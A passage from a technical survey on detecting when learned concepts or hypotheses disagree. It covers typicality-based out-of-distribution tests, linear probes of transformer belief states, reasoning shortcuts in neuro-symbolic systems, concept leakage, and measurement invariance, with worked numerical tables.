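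The background model serves the same purpose as Laskey's straw model. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the ratio of the two models' densities doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. But someone has to choose the background model, and that choice amounts to a guess about what anomalies look like.

The typicality test in the 2019 paper by Nalisnick and colleagues needs no second model. It averages the negative log-likelihoods of a batch of images, compares the result with the average for the training data, and flags the batch if the difference is large in either direction. In the CIFAR-10 results above, new photographs differ from the training average by 0.08 bits per dimension and house numbers by 1.00. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten.

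The test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with more categories, even with 150 images in each batch. For a Glow model trained on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR photographs overlapped almost completely, so no test that uses only those likelihoods could reliably separate them.

*LACToS* (2026), a method for finding anomalies within parts of an image, uses typicality because earlier work found typicality more effective than likelihood for whole images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures typicality with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. Its statistic divides the squared slope of the log-density by its curvature. For a bell curve in many dimensions, the statistic is 0 at the centre and about 1 where the samples lie, so a value near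 0 would flag an image whose likelihood is suspiciously high.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises most repairs for reducing the model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that computes an input's probability from many smaller calculations, and keeps the likelihood from each one. Like the typicality test, the method judges batches rather than single inputs. Keeping the intermediate values resembles how Jensen and colleagues traced a conflict to one part of MUNIN.

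### Unusual inputs and disputed ones

Like the novelty detector that flagged the big red cube, even a perfect alarm of this kind would respond to unusual objects whether or not the rules disagree about them. Suppose half of the objects a learner sees are red cubes and half are blue eggs, except for one blue cube and one red egg in every thousand. Separately, half of the objects are small and light and half are large and heavy, except for one small, heavy object and one large, light one in every thousand. Size and weight are unrelated to the labels.

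| Object | Probability | Conflict score | Disagreement between colour and shape rules (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, light red cube | 0.249 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Small, light blue cube | 0.0005 | 7.0 | 0.86 |
| Small, heavy red cube | 0.0005 | 7.0 | 0 |
| Small, light blue cube, once blue cubes are common | 0.125 | −1.0 | 0.86 |

The alarm can also miss a disagreement, as the last row shows. In that row, the learner has since seen a large unlabelled pile with equal numbers of red cubes, blue eggs, blue cubes and red eggs. Blue cubes are no longer unusual, so the alarm stops. The colour and shape rules still disagree about them as much as before, because nobody has supplied a label.

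*Bayesian Variational Autoencoders for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) suggests accounting for uncertainty about which generative model is right instead of trusting one model's likelihood. This restores a comparison between hypotheses, but the hypotheses are about which inputs occur. Several such models could all assign high probability to blue cubes without containing any information about whether a blue cube is a rube. A low probability is a good reason to examine an input more closely, but we still have to apply both rules to find out whether they give different answers for it.

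## Reading a posterior out of a transformer's activations

A neural network has no written list of rules to compare, but it might form a posterior as it learns to predict. That posterior would be present in its activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such a posterior in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They trained it on sequences from a random process simple enough that they could calculate the exact posterior at every step.

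### A machine with three hidden states

The process is a hidden Markov model, a machine that moves at random between hidden states and emits a visible token at each step. This one, called Mess3, has three states and the tokens A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05, and then emits a token. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. In the same way, state 2 mostly emits B and state 3 mostly emits C.

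The current state is a latent variable, and its posterior given the tokens so far is the observer's belief state. After each token, the observer updates this belief in two steps. The observer first accounts for a possible move between states, which changes a belief of b in any state to 0.05 + 0.85b, then multiplies each result by the probability that the state would emit the observed token and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1.

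| Tokens so far | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Probability that the next token is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.504 |

The last two rows contain the same tokens but give different beliefs, so token counts alone don't determine the belief. Since the three probabilities add up to one, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one state. The beliefs that an observer of Mess3 can reach form a fractal in this triangle.

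Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next token. It never received the hidden states or any hint of how many there were. For every possible sequence, they recorded the 64 numbers in the network's final layer, a, and calculated the exact belief, b. They then used ordinary regression to find the weights W and constants c that best fit

b ≈ Wa + c.

A small model fitted to activations in this way is called a linear probe. The probe's mean squared error was about 0.0004, and its output reproduced the fractal.

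Three controls make it unlikely that the fractal is an accident. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design alone. A probe fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs among the sequences made the best linear map send every sequence to the centre of the triangle.

But Mess3 can't show that the network represents anything beyond its next-token predictions. In the table, the probability of A is always 0.114 + 0.659 times the belief in state 1, so a linear probe could recover the belief from the predictions alone. A second process, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ, distinguishes beliefs from predictions. An observer of this process can have 36 beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the beliefs read from the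 network closely matched distances between the exact beliefs (R², the share of variation explained, was 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). The network had kept distinctions that matter only for later bits, although the probe had to read all the layers together to find them.

### Reading a belief and changing it

A probe can read a quantity that the network never uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) tested for this in *Pretty Linear Liars* by editing the same trained network's activations until the probe's reading changed to a different belief, then checking whether the next-token predictions changed as that belief implies.

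| How they found the belief | Error in reading the belief | Error in predictions after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty on large weights | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Training on the effects of edits | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

The probe that read the belief best had almost no control over the predictions. To see why, take a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of them. If the directions are uncorrelated, the probe gives each one the weight

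w = covariance with the belief / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty. Suppose one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5, while another hardly varies, with a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 10. The smallest edit that raises the reading by 1 then moves the first direction by only 0.005, so if the network uses just that direction, its predictions barely change. With λ/n at 0.1, the weights are 0.45 and 0.01, and the edit moves the first direction by 2.2.

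Testing on new sequences would not have exposed the problem, because the ordinary probe was more accurate on those too. Emneby and colleagues chose the size of the penalty by testing edits, which requires knowing what the network should predict for each belief. In Llama-2-7B, a language model, they looked for the direction that represents a person's year of birth. Edits based on the ordinary probe were no better than leaving the model alone, and edits based on the penalised probe removed only about half of the error.

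### From hidden states to rival rules

A belief about which state a machine is in differs from a belief about which rule is right. Ray, Riechers and Shai came closer to studying the second in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, where they trained transformers on sequences from two Mess3 machines with different settings. Each sequence comes entirely from one machine, chosen at random, so the network has to infer which machine is active as well as that machine's current state.

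The exact belief now has six numbers, three for each machine, and each machine's posterior is the sum of its three. If the numbers are 0.60, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.10, 0.06, 0.04, the first machine has a posterior of 0.80 and the second 0.20. The disagreement calculation then weights each machine's predictions by its posterior, as it does for the colour and shape rules. A linear probe recovered the six numbers on new sequences with an R² of about 0.985. A probe on an untrained network reached about 0.45, so a moderately good fit is weak evidence that a network has learned the belief.

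A similar set-up could give a network a posterior over the colour and shape rules. Suppose it trains on many games, each with its own labelled objects, where half the games use the colour rule and half use the shape rule. Some games begin with red cubes and blue eggs and then show a blue cube. Half of these label it "rube" and half "blegg", so the network's loss is lowest if it predicts 50% for each label. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves the general result that, with the usual loss function, the best possible predictor across many such tasks is the posterior predictive. The paper stresses that this posterior is over the tasks' latent variables, not over the network's weights. If a network trains only on a single pile of red cubes and blue eggs, its loss doesn't depend on what it predicts for a blue cube, so training doesn't push it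 to form such a posterior.

Their experiments suggest that real training can come close to this ideal. In one task, every sequence began with a description of a new five-state machine, and the entropy of a transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by less than 0.0001 bits on average. The match isn't always as close in the network's activations. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention, which combines information from different tokens, changes the ideal belief update.

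When several latent variables are independent, a network can represent them separately. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes an arrangement in which each variable has its own set of directions, at right angles to the others. For five independent three-state machines, a joint belief would take 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs would take only ten. A Bayesian network similarly splits a joint distribution into factors.

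### Language models and planted variables

These transformers were all trained on the process they were tested on. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead tests six pretrained language models on 20,000-token prompts of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of the hidden Markov models were newly designed, so they were probably absent from the training data. Late in each prompt, linear probes predicted the exact belief with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Inserting a different belief into the activations moved the predictions towards those the new belief implies, but inserting a random one did not.

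These R² values need some discounting because, for three of the four families of processes, the probes also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended on at most the one before. The models also predicted less accurately than the probes suggest. One of the larger models typically predicted about as well as an observer who uses only the last three to five letters.

The belief is harder to read when the transformer is trained on natural-looking prose. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had a language model write documents while a hidden variable with eight states influenced its word choice, then trained a small transformer on the text. A probe read the belief about the variable with an R² of 0.49. It reached 0.41 on a control network whose training text used the same eight states but different transitions between them. Most of the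 fit therefore came from recognising the current state, and only a small part from learning how the states follow one another.

### What the experimenter has to know

A belief probe is still the closest counterpart in a deep network to inspecting a latent variable. Like a query to a Bayesian network, the probe returns the posterior probability of each hidden state. Editing the activations corresponds to setting the variable.

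However, the experimenter supplies the list of values. Shai and colleagues knew the three states and their probabilities, and needed them to calculate the beliefs they fitted the probe to. They note that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, so even a perfect fit can't distinguish mechanisms with identical predictions, such as the two tanks in either order.

A good fit doesn't show that the experimenter chose the right model, either. Balcells and colleagues tried to read the beliefs of an observer who assumed the wrong hidden Markov model from activations recorded on data from another model in the same family. This worked well when the two models were similar and poorly when they weren't, but generally better than the similarity between the beliefs under the two models could explain.

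*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a search that doesn't require a list of hypotheses. It looks in a nine-billion-parameter language model for activations that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents, the shape that posteriors would form. Of 13 main candidates, only one had support from both prediction and intervention. Someone would still have to work out what each corner means.

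### Predictions that drift

Another test for a posterior is whether the network's predictions behave as Bayes' rule requires. For example, an imagined coin flip contains no evidence, so on average it can't change the prediction for the flip after it. Suppose a coin has come up heads in 3 of 10 flips, and all biases were equally likely at the start. The probability of heads on the next flip is (3 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 1/3. If an observer imagines that flip before predicting the one after it, imagined heads would raise the probability to 5/13 and imagined tails would lower it to 4/13. The average is 1/3 × 5/13 + 2/3 × 4/13, which is still 1/3.

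This is the martingale property, which any Bayesian posterior must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested it by having language models continue a series of observations. With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian observer, with GPT-4 the main exception. Violations were more common with 100 generated flips. For numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property even over a short run. Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in a prompt is not Bayesian in these models.

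All of those models are now old, and failing the test does not rule out Bayesian inference. An exact Bayesian observer of Mess3 would also fail, because the order of tokens matters in that process. After a single A, the probability of another A is 0.674 for the next token but 0.623 for the one after. Similarly, a language model that assigns some probability to a hidden pattern in the coin flips could be Bayesian and still fail. The violations do show that the models did not treat the flips as interchangeable, which is a fault when the flips are interchangeable.

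The fault also undermines a promising way of measuring uncertainty. If the property held, a user could have a model continue the data many times and compare the continuations. Some would settle near 25% heads and others near 40%, and the spread would measure the model's uncertainty about the coin's bias. This would reveal a posterior without a probe or a list of hypotheses. When generated flips shift the predictions by themselves, the spread no longer measures that uncertainty.

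### Maps that can match anything

The case for belief probes also depends on the probes being linear. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. To test this, researchers map the network's activations to new coordinates, some of which represent the variable. They replace those coordinates with values from another input, convert back to activations, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

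Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Each layer's activations identify the input exactly.
- For each layer, some setting of the activations produces any given output.
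- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If the activations identify the input, a complex enough map can itself compute the algorithm's variable from the input. After the swap, it can set the activations to values that produce whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then implements the algorithm, even though the network may contain nothing like it.

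Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had a single inner variable, the order in which the names appear. Complex maps matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random, untrained weights, even though those models could not do the task.

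A match is much more informative when the map is restricted. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's progress during training. The Mess3 result is informative for the same reason. Its linear map has 195 parameters and has to fit the beliefs for tens of thousands of sequences. It could not fit shuffled beliefs, which an unrestricted map could have fitted as well as the real ones.

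Sutter and colleagues accept this reply only in part. There is good evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues also know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. Another possible restriction is to require the map to work on new inputs. The complex map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in its training.

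### Probes on unfamiliar inputs

There is little evidence about belief probes on unfamiliar inputs, which is where hypotheses diverge. In the Mess3 experiment, every sequence of A, B and C that the network could receive was also a possible training sequence. Balcells and colleagues used processes that were new to the language models, but fitted new probes for each process, using beliefs they had already calculated.

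Agarwal and colleagues tested predictions on sequences longer than those in training. They compared their transformer with a version without attention in its top two layers. The table gives the average error in the entropy of the predictions, in bits.

| Network | 20 steps, as in training | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transformer | 0.00008 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| No attention in the top two layers | 0.0016 | 0.56 | 1.79 |

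On sequences of 20 steps, both networks look like nearly exact Bayesian predictors. At 50 steps, one is still close and the other is useless, since the entropy of five possible outcomes is at most 2.32 bits. *Universal priors* (2026) reports a milder change in transformers that nearly matched the exact Bayesian answer in training. At other sequence lengths, they behaved like a Bayesian observer who gives the evidence too much or too little weight.

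More evidence exists for probes that read other concepts. A probe is a rule learned from examples, so a "rube" probe trained on red cubes and blue eggs could learn to detect either colour or shape. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which probes for whether a statement is true failed on simple changes such as negation, possibly because they had learned something that merely correlated with truth in the training statements.

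Recent tests have found similar failures. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that predict how well language learners write did 37.9% worse on collections of texts they weren't trained on, apparently because they relied on cues such as topic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations.

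Probes for grammaticality generalized better. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) found that probes trained on one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others. Their accuracy was 7% or 14% higher when the phenomena matched, depending on which part of the sentence they read. So some probes keep their meaning in a new setting, but identifying them requires labelled examples from that setting. A labelled blue cube would provide this check for the "rube" probe, and it would also settle the choice between colour and shape without any probe.

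## Explicit concepts that learn the wrong meaning

A probe looks for a concept in a network that nobody designed to contain it, whereas neuro-symbolic systems start with named concepts. Their concept extractor, a neural network, turns raw input, such as an image, into values for these concepts, and a fixed set of written rules turns those values into an answer. A user can read both the concepts and the rules. But the training data usually contain only inputs and final answers, so each concept is a latent variable, and training can attach the wrong meaning to its name.

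### Two bits and a swap

Suppose each input consists of two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The same network reads both pictures, and the written rule for XOR is correct. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* that the network can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still get every label right. The table also shows what happens if an engineer reuses the two concepts for "and", which is 1 only if both bits are 1.

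| True bits | Bits the network reports | XOR, true | XOR, reported | "And", true | "And", reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The system is right on every XOR question and wrong on half of the "and" questions. More XOR examples would not help, since the swapped reading fits all of them. If the label were the sum of the bits, a single pair of 0s would rule out the swap, because the system would read them as 1s and predict 2.

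If the correct and swapped readings are equally probable, they never disagree about the XOR label. They disagree about "and" by 1 bit when the true bits match and by zero when the true bits differ. They always disagree by 1 bit about the value of each bit. Comparing only an ensemble's final answers on the XOR task would therefore reveal no disagreement, even if its members read every picture differently.

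### Counting the wrong readings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study this failure under the name "reasoning shortcut". For an input x, a typical system gives label y the probability

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | c) P(c | x).

The sum runs over all combinations c of concept values. The first factor comes from the rules, and the second comes from the concept extractor. A reasoning shortcut is an extractor that gives the training labels the highest possible likelihood even though its concepts don't match the true ones.

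Their main example is a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. An extractor that reports pedestrians as red lights still makes the car stop every time it should. But an ambulance that reuses the extractor and may ignore red lights in an emergency could drive into a pedestrian. The concepts also explain the car's behaviour incorrectly, because the system reports a red light where there is only a pedestrian.

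The written rules make it possible to count such readings before training anything. Let g be a combination of true concept values, α a map from true values to reported ones, and β the rules. A reading fits the training data if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the data.

Only one of the maps that pass this test is the correct reading, and the others are shortcuts. If the extractor reads both pictures at once, α can be any map between combinations. Each of the two combinations with an XOR of 0 can map to either of those two, which gives 2² = 4 possibilities. The two with an XOR of 1 also give 4, so 4 × 4 = 16 maps pass, and 15 of them are shortcuts. With three bits, where XOR is 1 if the number of 1s is odd, 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps pass.

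If the same network reads each picture separately, only four maps are possible: the correct one, one that swaps 0 and 1, "always 0" and "always 1". The correct map and the swap both fit the two-bit task, but only the correct map fits the three-bit task, because flipping three bits turns an odd number of 1s into an even number.

The number of maps to check grows extremely fast with the number of concepts, so a program called countrss estimates the count for larger tasks. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, such as the one between 0 and 1 in XOR. An ordinary network can't be checked this way because it has no written rules to test the maps against. The count also assumes that the list of named concepts is correct, so the M-open problem applies here too. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes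 the case where the true concepts differ from the named ones as unexplored.

### Digits that add up correctly

Marconato and colleagues tested three neuro-symbolic systems, DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks. The first two tasks were three-bit XOR and adding two handwritten digits, with every combination of inputs in the training data. For each system and task, they collected 30 training runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. No run learned a shortcut when the network read each input separately, but every XOR run and between 83% and 100% of the addition runs did when it read all the inputs together.

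Reading the digits separately didn't prevent wrong readings when the training data left out some combinations. In the next test, the training data contained only the sums 0+6, 2+8, 4+6 and 4+8 for even digits, and 1+5, 3+7, 1+9 and 3+9 for odd ones. Both of the wrong readings below give the right answer for all eight sums.

| True digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
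| Even and odd exchanged | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Only three digits used | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

For the new sum 0+2, the first reading gives 12 and the second gives 6. The equations allow six readings of the even digits and six of the odd ones, so 36 readings fit and 35 of them are wrong. Marconato and colleagues count 49 in total. Someone who noticed the first error could repair it by renaming the digits, but the second can't be repaired because a reported 4 could be a 1, 2, 6 or 7.

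The scores below are F1 scores, which combine what fraction of a class's instances a system finds with how often it is right when it reports that class. A perfect score is 100.

| Training | Scored on | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | Sums | 85.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Sums only | Digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sums, plus labelled 4s and 9s | Digits | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
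| The same, plus an entropy term | Digits | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |

Two of the systems got nearly every sum right, but all three misread almost every digit. The confusion matrices show that DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks used only three digits in their readings.

In theory, labels for the 4s and 9s are enough to identify every digit. Once the 4 is known, the sums determine the 6 and the 8, and these determine the 0 and the 2. The 9 determines the other odd digits in the same way. In practice, these labels alone helped Semantic Loss a little and did not help the other two systems. Those two learned most of the digits once Marconato and colleagues also added an entropy term, which rewards the network for using all ten digits equally often. Even when counting shows that only one perfect solution remains, training may not reach it.

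Training on a second task can replace concept labels. From the sums 0+1, 0+2 and 1+3 alone, a system could read 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 0, 1 and 4. Learning products as well can rule out this reading, because it gives 1 instead of 0 for the product of 0 and 2. The three systems had digit scores of about 0 when they learned only sums, and between 98.3 and 99.8 when they learned sums and products together. The second task has to be one that the wrong reading would fail. Learning "and" alongside XOR would rule out swapping 0 and 1, but learning whether two bits are equal would not.

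Some remedies remove only certain shortcuts. For example, a network that must also reconstruct the original picture from its concepts can't label pictures of 1 and 2 as the same digit. It could still swap the even and odd digits, because each of the ten would still have its own label.

### The cost of correct driving concepts

The same researchers then used frames from dashboard cameras, with 21 concepts such as "red light" and "person" and four actions such as "stop". DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and only 39.4 on concepts. With concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5, but its action score fell to 68.2. A developer who chose between the two versions by action score would pick the one with the lower concept score.

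Labelling concepts takes a lot of work, and in the worst case, ruling out all shortcuts requires labels for every combination of concepts. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the number of labels needed by comparing each input with a few labelled examples in the network's internal features. With one labelled example per concept, DeepProbLog's concept score rose from 4% to 96% on a version of the even-and-odd task and from 25% to 94% on a puzzle about coloured shapes. The method relies on each concept forming its own cluster in those features, which is more plausible for digits than for street scenes. It also improved the driving concepts, but *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* lists it as not preventing all shortcuts there.

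### An ensemble that disagrees about concepts

If the labels can't determine what a concept means, the system could at least report that the meaning is open. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, do this with an ensemble of concept extractors. BEARS trains them one after another. The t-th extractor maximises

log-likelihood of the labels + γ₁ KL(pₜ ‖ average of p₁, …, pₜ) + γ₂ H(pₜ).

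Here pₜ is the extractor's distribution over concepts, KL measures how far pₜ is from the average of the extractors so far, H is the entropy of pₜ, and γ₁ and γ₂ weight the two terms. Training rewards the extractor for getting the labels right while using different concepts from earlier extractors. One extractor might classify both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another might classify both as "pedestrian". Averaging their outputs gives uncertain predictions for these two concepts but confident ones for green lights, which every successful extractor has to recognise.

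Many members of a deep ensemble can learn the same shortcut, as the copies of BERT did. D-BAT and ACE train networks to disagree, but only on unlabelled examples from the new setting. The extractors in BEARS can also disagree on familiar inputs, because they can differ about the named concepts even when their final answers are the same.

The table shows calibration error, the average gap between a system's confidence in its concepts and how often they are correct. The digit task used only the digits 0 to 4, with sums that determine the meaning of 0 but not the meanings of the other digits.

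| Method | Digits, familiar sums | Digits, new sums | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 69% | 87% | 84% |
| With a deep ensemble | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| With BEARS | 37% | 38% | 58% |

BEARS was confident about 0 and uncertain about the other digits, as it should be. But the 58% error on driving is still very large. BEARS also made DeepProbLog's confidence in the familiar sums slightly less accurate, raising that error from 2% to 9%.

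The uncertainty from BEARS helped in choosing which concepts to label. On a task with coloured shapes, labelling the most uncertain objects first raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 requests. Accuracy levelled off at around 75% when objects were chosen at random or by the uncertainty of DeepProbLog alone. BEARS usually needs only five to ten extractors, but capturing all the ambiguity could require one for every reading that fits.

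### Why separate probabilities hide the tie

A single extractor usually can't express this kind of uncertainty. Suppose the true bits are 1 and 0. A system that allows for both readings should give (1, 0) and (0, 1) a probability of 0.5 each. But most extractors output a separate probability for each concept and treat the concepts as independent. If each bit has a probability of 0.5 of being 1, all four combinations have a probability of 0.25, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the correct XOR label gets a probability of only 0.5. Training penalises this, so the extractor settles on one reading.

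van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, proved that models of this type can never represent uncertainty over certain combinations of concepts. The probabilities of single arrows in the cell-signalling graphs had a similar weakness. BEARS avoids the problem by averaging whole extractors. *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) uses one extractor that fills in the concepts step by step, so later values can depend on earlier ones. According to Marconato and colleagues, its calibration and its concept accuracy on unfamiliar inputs match or exceed those of BEARS.

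These methods also need a prior over the readings. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) uses the symmetries of the rules to derive its target, which is equal probability for all concept values that the data can't distinguish. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) instead adds a prior based on an ontology, a formal description of how concepts relate. Such a prior can favor one reading over another only if the ontology treats them differently. For example, a statement that is equally true of 0 and 1 could not rule out a reading that swaps them.

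### When the rules are learned too

A concept bottleneck model also passes its input through named concepts, but it learns the last step from data instead of using written rules, which leaves even more room for error. Suppose the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and in the training data, whenever only one digit is odd, it is the first. A model could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second from the first. It would get every training label right, but an even digit followed by an odd one would give −1 instead of 1.

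*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) reports that combining several remedies often failed to recover both the concepts and the rule. Labelling the concepts can make them accurate, but the model may still learn the wrong rule.

Language models can fail in a similar way. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* cites work by Stein and colleagues in which models generated both the concepts and the program for a task. The models sometimes produced concepts with little basis in the input and still reached high accuracy. The counting method doesn't apply directly here because ambiguous rules are not the cause of the failure.

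### Scores that carry unnamed information

Even a concept that looks accurate can encode information its name doesn't cover. Suppose a network gives "cube" a score of 0.99 for red cubes and 0.90 for blue cubes. The concept is always right when its score is rounded to yes or no, but the next layer receives the unrounded score and can recover the colour from it. Researchers call this concept leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

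*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model reaches with its own concept scores minus the best accuracy possible with the true concepts. Suppose every object is a cube, half of them are red and the task is to predict colour. The true concept allows an accuracy of 50%. Scores that reveal the colour allow 100%, so the leakage is 50 percentage points. The true concept contains no information about colour, while the score contains one bit.

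Leakage makes it harder to correct the model by hand. If a person sets the "cube" score to exactly 1, the information about colour disappears and the final answer may get worse, even though the object is a cube. A change in lighting that lowered the score from 0.99 to 0.90 would also change the predicted colour. Testing how accurately the model identifies cubes would not reveal either problem.

Low leakage doesn't guarantee that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage as how much more information the predicted concepts carry about the label than the true ones do. Leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for one that outputs a probability distribution for each concept, and 0.002 for a model called ECBM. ECBM's score is low because it predicts the label directly from the image. The paper trained each model only once, so the ranking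 of the first two is uncertain.

Rounding the scores before the next layer uses them removes the difference between 0.99 and 0.90. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on the information passed on. Rounding can also reduce accuracy when the named concepts don't contain everything the task requires, as *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes for models that may use only their concepts. In such cases, leakage is a sign that the list of concepts is incomplete, and adding the missing concept would be better than hiding it in another concept's score.

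### The same questionnaire in two groups

Psychologists have long had a test for whether a named latent variable means the same thing in two groups. A questionnaire infers a trait, such as extraversion, from people's answers to several statements, called items. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the standard definition of measurement invariance, due to Meredith: people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. The usual model is

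answer to item i = τᵢ + λᵢ × trait + noise.

The loading λᵢ is how strongly answers to item i depend on the trait, and the intercept τᵢ is the average answer among people whose trait is zero.

The test has three levels. Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same traits in both groups. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which lets researchers compare how the trait relates to other variables. Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, which researchers need before they can compare the groups' average trait levels. To check each level, researchers fit one model to both groups, force the loadings and then the intercepts to be equal, and see how much worse the fit becomes.

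Suppose two groups have the same average extraversion, but the second agrees more readily with one item. The item has a loading of 0.8, and its intercept is 0.5 higher in the second group. Anyone who assumes equal intercepts will infer that the second group's average extraversion is about 0.63 higher (0.5/0.8). The table shows the trait difference one would infer from each of three items under different kinds of shift. The last item is reversed, so agreeing with it indicates low extraversion.

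| Item | Loading | Only the first item shifts, by 0.5 | Every answer shifts by 0.5 | Shifts of 0.5, 0.25 and −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I am outgoing" | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| "I like parties" | 0.4 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.63 |
| "I am quiet" | −0.8 | 0 | −0.63 | 0.63 |

In the first two cases, the items are inconsistent with one another, and a test of scalar invariance can detect the problem. In the last column, every intercept shifts in proportion to its loading, so the model becomes τᵢ + λᵢ × (trait + 0.625) + noise. A real difference in the trait would produce the same model, so no test on the answers to these items can distinguish the shift from a real difference, however many people respond. For the same reason, comparing the members of an ensemble cannot reveal an error they all share.

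### Personality tests for language models

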